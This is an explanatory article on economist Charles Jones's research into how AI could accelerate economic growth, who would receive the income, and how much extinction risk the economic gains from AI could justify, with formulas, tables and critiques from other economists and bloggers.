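# Charles I. Jones on AI, economic growth and existential risk

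## What has Chad Jones written about AI, and what ideas does it rest on?

Charles I. (Chad) Jones is an economist at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business who studies long-run economic growth, including why average incomes in countries like the United States keep rising and what determines how fast. Since the late 2010s he has also used growth models to study artificial intelligence. Part of this work is about how much richer AI could make people and how soon. The rest is about the possibility that AI kills everyone, and how much of that risk the economic gains could justify.

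In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones laid out the theory of growth behind his work on AI. It starts from an insight that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize: most goods can serve only one user at a time, but any number of people can use the same idea. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, while a vaccine invented once can benefit billions of people. Average income therefore depends on the total number of ideas people have ever found, and in the long run it keeps growing only if the number of people searching for ideas grows too. AI interests growth economists so much because software that could do research would add searchers without adding people. Once one such program existed, running a billion copies would require only more computers.

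### The five papers

Chad Jones's earliest work on AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), a book chapter with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones that he dates to 2019. It examines how AI would affect growth and the division of income between workers and the owners of capital. It also discusses "singularities", in which growth speeds up so much that income becomes infinite at a finite date. The chapter draws on the economist William Baumol's idea that growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good we get at the rest. This idea runs through everything Jones has written on AI since.

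Jones then turned to AI's existential risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *AER: Insights* in December 2024, he asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. His next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), is about how much it would be worth paying to reduce that risk. The performance of OpenAI's o1 Pro model prompted him to write it. He gave the model a problem about optimal population that took him an hour or two at the whiteboard, and in five minutes it produced five pages of equations and the right answer. He concluded that AI was changing a lot faster than he had thought.

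The fourth paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), returns to growth. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti ask how much of past growth came from automation, the switch of tasks from human labour to machines or software, and what that implies for AI. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to the summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The paper is still a draft, and Jones lists the May 2026 text as version 0.5.

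The fifth work, the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, draws on the other four. The National Bureau of Economic Research released it as a working paper in January 2026, and the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published it that summer in a symposium on AI.

Jones developed nearly all the ideas behind his work on AI for other purposes. His *Curriculum Vita* (2026) lists a 2007 paper on the value of life and health spending, a 2011 paper on weak links in poor countries' economies, "Life and Growth" from 2016, and a 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find. His argument about AI draws on all four.

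### Two scenarios

Jones opens the essay with two possible futures that he regards as extremes, one in which AI drastically accelerates growth and one in which AI is "business as usual".

On the Stanford podcast that McDowell (2026) wrote up, Jones said that the leaders of the big AI laboratories have been telling the first story for ten years or more. In it, AI learns to write software, and its makers then use it to improve AI itself until it can do anything that a person can do at a computer. These virtual workers are easy to copy, so there could soon be billions of them, running perhaps a hundred times faster than people. They would invent better chips, better medicines and, critically, better robots, since much work happens in factories, classrooms and construction sites. Developing the robots might take a decade of trial and error, after which machines could do every task that humans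 can. In the models that growth economists use to understand history, that makes growth explode, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

Jones does not treat any of these steps as certain, but he sees no obvious point at which the sequence must fail. He is thinking about the next 25 years, rather than the next three or five. By June 2026 he thought the first step was well under way, and that AI able to do everything the best software engineer can do on a computer was either already here or less than five years away.

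The second story begins with a chart of income per person in the United States, which has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that pace it doubles every 35 years, and it has risen roughly twentyfold over the whole period. Income fell far below this trend in the Great Depression but was back on it a decade later. The same 150 years brought electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Most of these are what economists call general purpose technologies, whose effects spread through the whole economy, yet none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. AI would also not be the first technology to help with finding ideas. Many of the earlier ones automated parts of research, for instance through better scientific instruments, as the essay points out in a passage quoted by the journal's managing editor, Taylor (2026).

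Jones argues that electricity could remake factories and cities without changing the growth rate because ideas get harder to find. Growth depends on how much research people do and how much each unit of research yields, and the yield keeps falling. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In slides for a talk on growth, Jones (2024) put the research effort behind it in the 2010s at 18 times its level in the 1970s. If the pace of doubling stayed the same, a given amount of research in the 2010s produced about one-eighteenth of the proportional improvement it had in the 1970s. He reports the same pattern in agriculture and health, and calls it the Red Queen theory, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

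The gains from a single technology shrink in the same way. Once electricity is everywhere, further improvements to it are small, and growth would slow if nothing new came along. On this view, each great invention changed the economy enormously, but it only kept growth from slowing, so its effect isn't visible in a chart of growth rates. AI might be the next such invention and keep growth at 2 percent for another fifty years.

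Jones calls this a hypothesis. It is hard to test because we can't observe how the economy would have grown in the twentieth century without electricity. It is also weaker evidence against the first scenario than it looks. If growth has held steady only because research effort kept rising, a technology that could multiply research effort many times might break the pattern.

Jones, whose doctoral dissertation included the chart, admits a bias towards the second story. Even so, he told the San Francisco audience that the first story persuaded him over a 25-year horizon, and he described another stretch of 2 percent growth as the worst case, catastrophes aside. In the June 2026 podcast he said he no longer thought the straight line was a good guide to the next 30 years. Taylor took a calmer message from the published essay, that the effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. The idea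 of weak links makes the two readings compatible.

### Weak links

Weak links are tasks that are all needed for production, so the worst-performed ones limit total output. The essay's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Record cold at launch had made its O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the craft, brittle enough to leak. The seal that failed cost $25, according to Jones, and the quality of everything else on board did not prevent the explosion. The accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of economic development.

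Jones applies the same idea to automation. If 17 of a chain's 20 links were infinitely strong, the chain would still hold only as much as the other three could bear. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, so every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

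His everyday example is the computer. A modern one has about 100 million times as many transistors as a machine from the 1970s, but Jones guesses that his own productivity has perhaps doubled. The computer inverts a matrix (a routine step in statistical work) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and people have not become much faster at that.

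This example is about ordinary computers, though, and it applies to AI only as long as choosing the question remains a human job. Jones doubts that will last long. In September 2025 he expected AI to learn to ask the right questions in his own field within about five years. He thought running a company would take much longer to automate, if only because people may insist on having a human in charge. His argument requires only that some essential tasks, whichever they are, stay slow to improve long after the others have been automated. In his model with Tonetti, human workers always do those tasks, but he allows that land and natural resources could play the same role.

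With this in hand, the essay's three main claims are quick to state.

1. Automating intelligence could well make growth accelerate, even though US growth has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years.
2. Weak links are likely to slow the acceleration, because the large gains have to wait until the vast majority of those links have been automated. In the simulations with Tonetti the wait lasts for decades.
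3. Weak links may nevertheless bring the risks forward, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. Somebody might, for example, use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The Challenger fits the third claim better than the second, because one failed part destroyed the value of all the others. In the desk computer example, a task that has not improved limits the gains from one that has. An economy with spares and backups could face strong limits of this kind and still be less exposed to the failure of a single part, so evidence for slow gains is not automatically evidence for fast harm. Jones cautions that the essay's perspective "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions" (quoted in Kling 2026, *AI links, 8/21/2026*).

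### Weighing riches against survival

Jones has to compare the value of being richer with the value of being alive before he can say what chance of extinction the gains from AI could justify. He uses two standard tools to make the comparison.

The first is the diminishing value of consumption. An extra thousand dollars means a great deal to a poor person and very little to a billionaire. Jones says he doesn't need a fourth flat-screen television, but he would very much like more days of life to enjoy the Bay Area. Hardly anyone disputes that the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, so the important question is how fast. Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), is the single number that describes this rate.

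When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, or "log", which is a common choice in economic models. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so going from $50,000 a year to $100,000 is worth as much as going from $5 million to $10 million. Well-being has no ceiling because consumption can always double again, but each equal gain takes more money than the last.

If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before. Because a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. From any starting level, the first doubling delivers half of all the well-being that further consumption could add, and a hundredfold increase delivers 99 percent. If γ is 3, the first doubling delivers three quarters. Any γ above 1 produces a ceiling, and the higher γ is, the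 faster the gains from extra consumption shrink.

γ is called "risk aversion" because it affects which gambles you should take. Suppose a coin toss will either permanently halve your consumption or raise it. With log utility, you should take the bet if winning would more than double your consumption. With γ at 2, you should refuse it however large the prize, because halving your consumption would lower your well-being by as much as reaching its ceiling would raise it. The gamble in *The A.I. Dilemma* has death in place of the halving, and the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on γ.

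But γ describes only how quickly extra consumption loses its value, not how much better a given life is than no life at all. To measure that, Jones uses the value of a statistical life, which is calculated from what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. Jones says US agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation use about the same figure when they decide how safe a highway should be or how many pollution scrubbers a firm must install.

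The $10 million value of a statistical life is based on small risks to individuals in a world that carries on without them. It doesn't imply that anyone would accept that sum for certain death, and it leaves out whatever people would lose from the end of humanity beyond their own deaths. Jones puts US income per person at around $90,000 a year, which makes a statistical life worth about 110 years of income. As people get richer, this value rises faster than their income because the goods they would give up to stay alive matter less and less to them. Jones concluded from this in "Life and Growth", years before his papers on AI risk, that a rich enough society may do well to slow its growth or steer invention towards saving lives.

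## How soon could AI speed up growth, and who would receive the income?

### What partial automation can add

Weak links limit the gain from automating only part of the economy, and Jones and Tonetti derive a short formula for that limit. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks while the output of all other tasks stays the same.

Let s be the share of GDP that those tasks account for today, and σ the elasticity of substitution. If the output of the automated tasks grows by a factor a and the output of the others by a factor b, GDP grows by a factor G, where

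G^(−k) = s × a^(−k) + (1 − s) × b^(−k), with k = (1 − σ)/σ.

When σ is below 1, k is positive, so the term with a shrinks to zero as a becomes infinite. With b fixed at 1, that leaves G^(−k) = 1 − s, or

G = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5, this works like travel time. If a flight takes a third of your journey and becomes instantaneous, the journey takes two-thirds as long, so you could make 50 percent more trips. Faster flights can't raise the gain above 50 percent, because the rest of the journey takes as long as before.

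The formula gives these gains in GDP:

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour (one-third of GDP) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti calculate cognitive labour's one-third share of GDP as half of the two-thirds that goes to workers. Their March 2026 draft uses σ = 0.3 and reports a gain of 18 percent, but the exact answer rounds to 19 percent.

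The published essay also includes a 19 percent figure, apparently calculated from different inputs. Taylor's post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist, links the 19 percent to AI replacing half of all economic inputs. That is correct if σ is 0.2. If σ is 0.3, replacing half of inputs would add 35 percent to GDP, and if σ is 0.5, it would double GDP. The figure therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly.

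The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next, which matters a good deal for cognitive labour. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and doubled the output of those tasks, the equation for G, with σ at 0.3, would give a gain of 48 percent instead of 19. The true figure would presumably be lower than 48 percent, because not every accountant can become an electrician, but it could exceed 19 percent once people change jobs.

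### How much automation did for past growth

All of these are one-off gains. For growth to stay higher, machines have to keep taking over new tasks, so Jones and Tonetti look at how fast this has happened since 1950. They try to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from using more labour or capital. This growth averaged 1.2 percent a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023.

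Because no statistical agency records what fraction of tasks machines perform, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each was at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

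Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. When machines take over a task, workers can concentrate on the tasks that remain, and at σ = 0.3 this adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points a year. Subtracting that from 2.3 leaves about −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity. Improving machines must therefore account for about all of the 1.2 percent. Since capital receives only about 35 percent of income, machine productivity must have grown at least 3.6 points a year faster than human productivity, task for task.

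Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. The losses are smaller in individual industries, from 20 percent in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles, mostly because those calculations stop automation in 1987 instead of 1950. The "about half" in the February summary by Markus' Academy is therefore one of several results, which vary with the starting date.

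The weak point is ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If the true rate were half as high, the concentration of workers on fewer tasks would explain only 1.2 points of labour productivity growth, leaving 1.1 points to people and other causes. The minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in the software industry it would turn negative. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times, which would test whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent but not whether they are correct.

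### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas make machines more productive, so firms give machines more tasks, which raises output. Part of the extra output pays for research, which yields more ideas. But ideas get harder to find, and people improve at their own tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a rate they chose "via introspection".

They run the model in two ways. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March draft, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

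In the slides that Jones showed on 1 May 2026, the slow path rises from 2.5 percent to 2.6, and the fast path reaches 13 percent instead of just under 10. The estimated gap between machines and people also changed between earlier drafts, from at least 5 points in every industry in January to at least 3 by March. The qualitative result has stayed the same through these revisions, but relying on any particular date would be unwise.

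Each run can also end in three ways. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve. In the middle case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. On the slow path, the three endings would be indistinguishable for about 75 years.

In the middle case, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which the model represents with a single number. Growth settles at a steady rate if that number is below 1, but explodes if it is 1 or above and the population is growing. The computer calibration gives 2.06. The historical calibration gives 0.95, which is so close to the threshold that growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year.

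Long-run growth is also very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the loop's strength: people's improvement rate plus the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), all divided by the initial growth rate of GDP. With half the automation rate, the loop's strength is about 0.57 and long-run growth is 1.3 percent, with no lasting acceleration. With the original rate and σ at 0.5, the strength is 1.3 and growth explodes without any break from past trends. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, which in this model are upper limits for σ. This gives Jones and Tonetti reason to choose a low σ, but the estimates don't rule out 0.5.

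### Is the acceleration too slow?

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent on Jones's fast path. They disagree mostly about robots. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, because AI that learns generally no longer needs a separate invention for each task. Such a change would barely show up in the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

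Bayesian Investor's main evidence is a chart by the research group METR showing that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. These are computer tasks, and Bayesian Investor asserts rather than shows that the trend extends to physical work. Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. That goes too far, because scarce energy or land can also limit output. But machines can build power stations, so energy would probably limit output less than human labour does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore more about how long weak links last than about whether they exist.

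Dominic Coey's March 2026 post, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to an earlier set of the simulations. Coey's strongest point is that the model has only one kind of idea. A better drug and a better AI algorithm add to the same stock, so the model can't represent AI that improves AI. Coey also expects firms to aim research at the bottlenecks, whereas in the model a new idea raises machine productivity by the same proportion on every task. Firms have always had an incentive to target bottlenecks, so the historical automation rate already reflects some of this, but AI may make it much easier to do.

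Coey also proposes adding "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment. This alone would change little, because the model already includes capital, which grows with investment and can replace a person at a task. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, so their effect would still depend on the pace of automation. Coey further suggests that AI may help people do the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. This is a gap in the model, where a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. Coey acknowledges that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

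Jones answers the optimists mainly with history. Self-driving cars succeeded in a desert race in 2005, but more than 20 years later they still have not replaced most drivers. According to the blog Future Economist, he granted at a lecture in Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI's recent progress but thought they might overlook obstacles to using it widely. He and Tonetti regard their two paths as extremes and expect the actual path to combine elements of both. Even if adoption is slow, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

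Growth statistics could rule out the fast path fairly soon, because growth on that path exceeds 6 percent by 2030 in the March draft. They will be much less useful for testing the slow path, where income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

### The share that goes to capital

With weak links, better machines reduce the share of income that goes to their owners. At σ = 0.3, doubling the amount of one small task relative to everything else lowers its price by about 90 percent, so its share of income falls by about 80 percent. Machines also take over more tasks, which pushes the capital share up. In US private business, the two forces have roughly offset each other for long stretches, though the capital share rose from 35 percent in 1950 to 42 percent in 2023.

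The simulations' three endings divide income very differently. With full automation, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent. If people keep some tasks forever, it falls to zero, because machine services become so plentiful that nearly all income goes to scarce human work. In the middle case, it stays a little under 40 percent, even as growth accelerates.

Computers are Charles Jones's best evidence that an input's share of income can shrink as it becomes more abundant. Their share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even as computing power multiplied. Benjamin Jones, his co-author on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, makes the same point in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. Households spend many times more on restaurant meals than on computers and software,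 he writes, because computation costs almost nothing.

AI could still raise the capital share. Computer prices fell faster than computers took over new tasks, but AI might take over new tasks faster than its price falls. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the spread of machines to new tasks outweighs the fall in their prices, so the capital share rises even though no task can easily replace another.

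### Jobs and pay

In 2016, at a conference Jones attended, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. In the podcast that McDowell wrote up, Jones explains this by treating a job as a bundle of tasks, an idea he credits to the economist David Autor. If AI reads the easy scans, a radiologist can spend more time on hard cases. The remaining tasks are the weak links, so they become more valuable.

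Wages are most likely to fall when AI can do every task in a job. The worker then has to move to a second-best job, which usually pays less. Jones uses Uber drivers as the example in his slides. In the podcast, he said that most jobs contain parts that are hard to automate, but he made an exception for software engineers.

The example of the radiologists shows that partial automation can raise pay, but not that it will protect employment. Employment also depends on how much more of the product people want. More than 80 percent of American workers were in farming two hundred years ago and only 2 or 3 percent are today, even though machines never took over every farm task. Food became cheap, and people could eat only so much of it. Jones uses farming as a hopeful case because the workers found other jobs and unemployment did not trend upwards. He admits that this record is less comforting if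 AI and robots can eventually do the other jobs too.

### Sharing the gains

If labour income did collapse, Jones thinks society could afford to replace it, because GDP would be gigantic in a world where AI can do everything, and rich countries already redistribute a lot. He calls dividing that income a hard political problem and leaves it to political scientists. He is also less troubled by inequality itself than by poverty. His example is the iPhone, which made Steve Jobs very rich but which everybody else got to use.

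The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are much more worried about inequality. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) argues that past savers could not keep getting richer relative to everyone else indefinitely, because capital needed workers. A hammer, for example, loses value when there aren't enough people to use it. Full automation would remove that limit. The rich save more and earn higher returns, so their share of wealth can then keep growing from one generation to the next. Patel's summary of the essay describes the descendants of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

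As Brian Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Trammell and Patel regard a global, progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Their premise matches the full-automation outcome in Jones and Tonetti, where capital also receives all income, so the economics is not really in dispute. Trammell and Patel add a reason to doubt that higher total income makes sharing easier, which is that people who no longer work can't threaten to strike, and capital can move to whichever country taxes it least.

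Jones is less worried about how people would spend their time. Economic models assume that people dislike work and do it for the pay, and annual working hours have fallen in most countries for decades, though not for American graduates. Retirees are among the happiest people in surveys. Jones admits he would miss building growth models, but says he and his friends could still meet at conferences and have an AI teach them the latest one. He also expects people to keep paying for some things because a human does them. A phone can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet more people than ever watch chess online. Many of the jobs that survive for this reason might be enjoyable, which Jones points out could lower their pay.

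## How much risk of extinction would the gains from AI justify?

In the 2023 working paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones builds two models of the choice between growth and survival. In the first, society uses AI for a number of years and then turns it off. In the second, society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. In both, a planner adds up everyone's well-being and counts death as zero. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

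### Using AI for a limited time

Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level, and humanity's chance of having survived is e^(−δT). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever.

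To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the well-being from a year at consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million and has 40 years remaining, each year is worth $250,000. Dividing that by consumption per person in the United States, about $40,000, gives a current v(c) of about 6.

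Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g. It also carries an extinction risk δ, which brings an expected loss of δ × v(c) as a fraction of consumption, where v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The gain exceeds the loss as long as v(c) is below g/δ. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so it is worth using AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from 6 today.

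How long that takes depends on γ. If today's consumption is 1, log utility (γ = 1) makes v(c) equal to 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c is 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 percent a year. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
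|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start using AI, whatever γ is. The break-even value of δ is 1.67 percent.

Jones calls the two values of δ, the annual risk of extinction from AI, "completely made up", but with log utility the answer depends almost entirely on δ. At 1.5 percent, AI would run for about 7 years, with a total risk of 10 percent. At 0.5 percent, it would run for 140 years, until people consumed 1.2 million times as much as today, and the total risk would be 50 percent. The planner would accept a larger total risk of extinction with a safer AI because it would be worth using for much longer.

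The model also assumes that growth stops permanently when AI is turned off. Tom Houlden, whom Jones thanks in the paper, removed this assumption in a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). If the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, the best length of time to run AI with γ just above 1 falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, it is best never to start AI if the discount rate is below about 7 percent. The discount rate is how much less the planner values well-being for each year it lies in the future. So the 4.5 years in the table depend on the assumption that the economy would stagnate without AI.

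People with different incomes would also choose differently. With γ at 2, v(c) is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. The first would start AI at a yearly risk of up to 4 percent, the second only at a risk below 0.8 percent. Jones concludes that poor people should be more willing to gamble, which assumes that they share in the growth. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), households that can't buy shares in AI companies may want to veto AI even when the total gains are positive, because they lose their incomes while the gains go to others.

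### Taking the risk once

In the second model, δ is instead the one-time probability that everyone dies when society adopts AI. If humanity survives, it faces no further risk from AI. Jones calculates the risk cutoff, the highest δ at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare, so he doesn't have to guess δ.

With γ at 2, well-being in any year is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and 1 percent of people die each year, which makes an effective discount rate of 2 percent. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. Welfare per person alive today is then

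7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

The 350 is what the future would be worth if everyone were at the ceiling from the first day. The 25 is the loss from getting there gradually. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, that loss shrinks to 1/0.12, or 8.3, and welfare rises to 341.7. The planner should adopt AI if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the cutoff for δ is 4.9 percent.

Infinite consumption would add only the remaining 8.3, raising welfare to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1 percent. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity", since we would all end up as rich as Bill Gates.

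If AI also halves mortality, to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and the effective discount rate falls to 1.5 percent. Welfare is then 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458.0, and the cutoff jumps to 29 percent. These are the cutoffs in Jones's paper:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
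| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ of 1 or less, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100 percent, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1, in line with much of economics. That is a reasonable argument against log utility for extreme gains, but it doesn't show that γ should be 2. At a γ of 1.5, a common estimate, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 10 percent for fast growth alone, twice the cutoff at 2.

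The ceiling itself may also not be fixed. Houlden relays Philip Trammell's point that someone with unlimited money today can live better than someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. If AI invents new goods, it may raise the ceiling as well as bring people closer to it, in which case 7.1 percent is too low.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower cutoffs. With γ at 1.5, growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner accepts at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. (Their text gives this as 0.0028 percent, but their table lists 0.0028 as a probability.) With log utility and the same growth and discount rates, the planner accepts up to 45 percent.

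Most of the difference between Growiec and Prettner's result and Jones's comes from how they value being alive. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at subsistence, instead of fitting it to what people pay for safety. Their figures match a calculation in which people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's work. Using 6 in their formula would raise their 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their result is therefore weak evidence that Jones's cutoffs are too high, though it shows how much depends on the value of a year of life, which Jones takes from small risks to individuals.

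They also consider an AI that is safe at first and kills everyone later. In the same case, the planner would accept extinction as a certainty if it came at least 196 years after AI took control, or about 63 years with Jones's value of life. A discount rate of 3 percent gives little weight to anyone who would have lived after that.

### Longer lives and future people

Longer lives matter so much because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction. Extra consumption adds little once utility is near its ceiling, but each extra year of life at that level is worth as much as the one before. If AI halved mortality but did not raise growth, the cutoff with γ at 2 would still be 26 percent, so faster growth accounts for only 3 of the 29 percentage points.

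The comparison favors AI because it assumes that mortality would stay at 1 percent forever without AI, though medicine would presumably improve anyway. If ordinary research halved mortality just as soon, the cutoff would fall back to about 4 percent. The health benefit of AI depends on how much sooner it would deliver the cures, which the model cannot represent.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the case for longer lives further. He considers only what would be best for people alive now, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years of life, the threshold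 would be 33 percent.

This is Jones's mortality effect with consumption left out and no discounting. A 3 percent discount rate alone lowers the 97 percent to 44 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery, where refusing the operation is also dangerous. The analogy works for an individual patient, but a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, and extinction would not. A reply to a critic under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong describes the focus on existing people as one possible component of a fuller moral view, not the view the post's author would endorse overall.

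In Jones's model, caring more about the future clearly favours caution only if AI does not change mortality. He lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, so the effective rate, including mortality, is 0.55 percent. With γ at 2, infinite consumption then raises welfare only from 1,233 to 1,273, and the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. As the effective rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because the planner would be risking an almost endless future for a limited gain.

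If AI also halves mortality, the effective rate falls to 0.05 percent. Dividing 7 by 0.0005 gives 14,000, and the cutoff is then 91 percent. The cutoff is the same when γ is 3.

That result depends on counting additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner values every added person as much as the people already here. He argues that this isn't important and gives a second example with a fixed number of births, where doubling life expectancy doubles the number of people alive at any time and the planner accepts up to a 50 percent risk. But 50 percent is far below 91 percent, so faster population growth does matter. The 29 percent cutoff is better supported, since the same arithmetic applies to people alive today who have no children and discount their own future by 1 percent a year.

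The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, asks why AI should change death rates but not birth rates. If AI raised population growth from 1 to 2 percent, the acceptable risk in harsimony's version would rise from 30 to 52 percent, and even faster growth could justify near-certain extinction. To avoid this, harsimony lets each additional person count for less as the population grows. The acceptable risk is 36 percent if value rises with the logarithm of population. It drops to 8 percent if the value of each additional person falls more sharply than that.

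The 36 percent figure should be set aside because it gives no weight to the people already alive. To simplify the equation, harsimony sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The 8 percent figure uses the actual population. Extra people then add almost nothing, so the figure is close to Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption alone.

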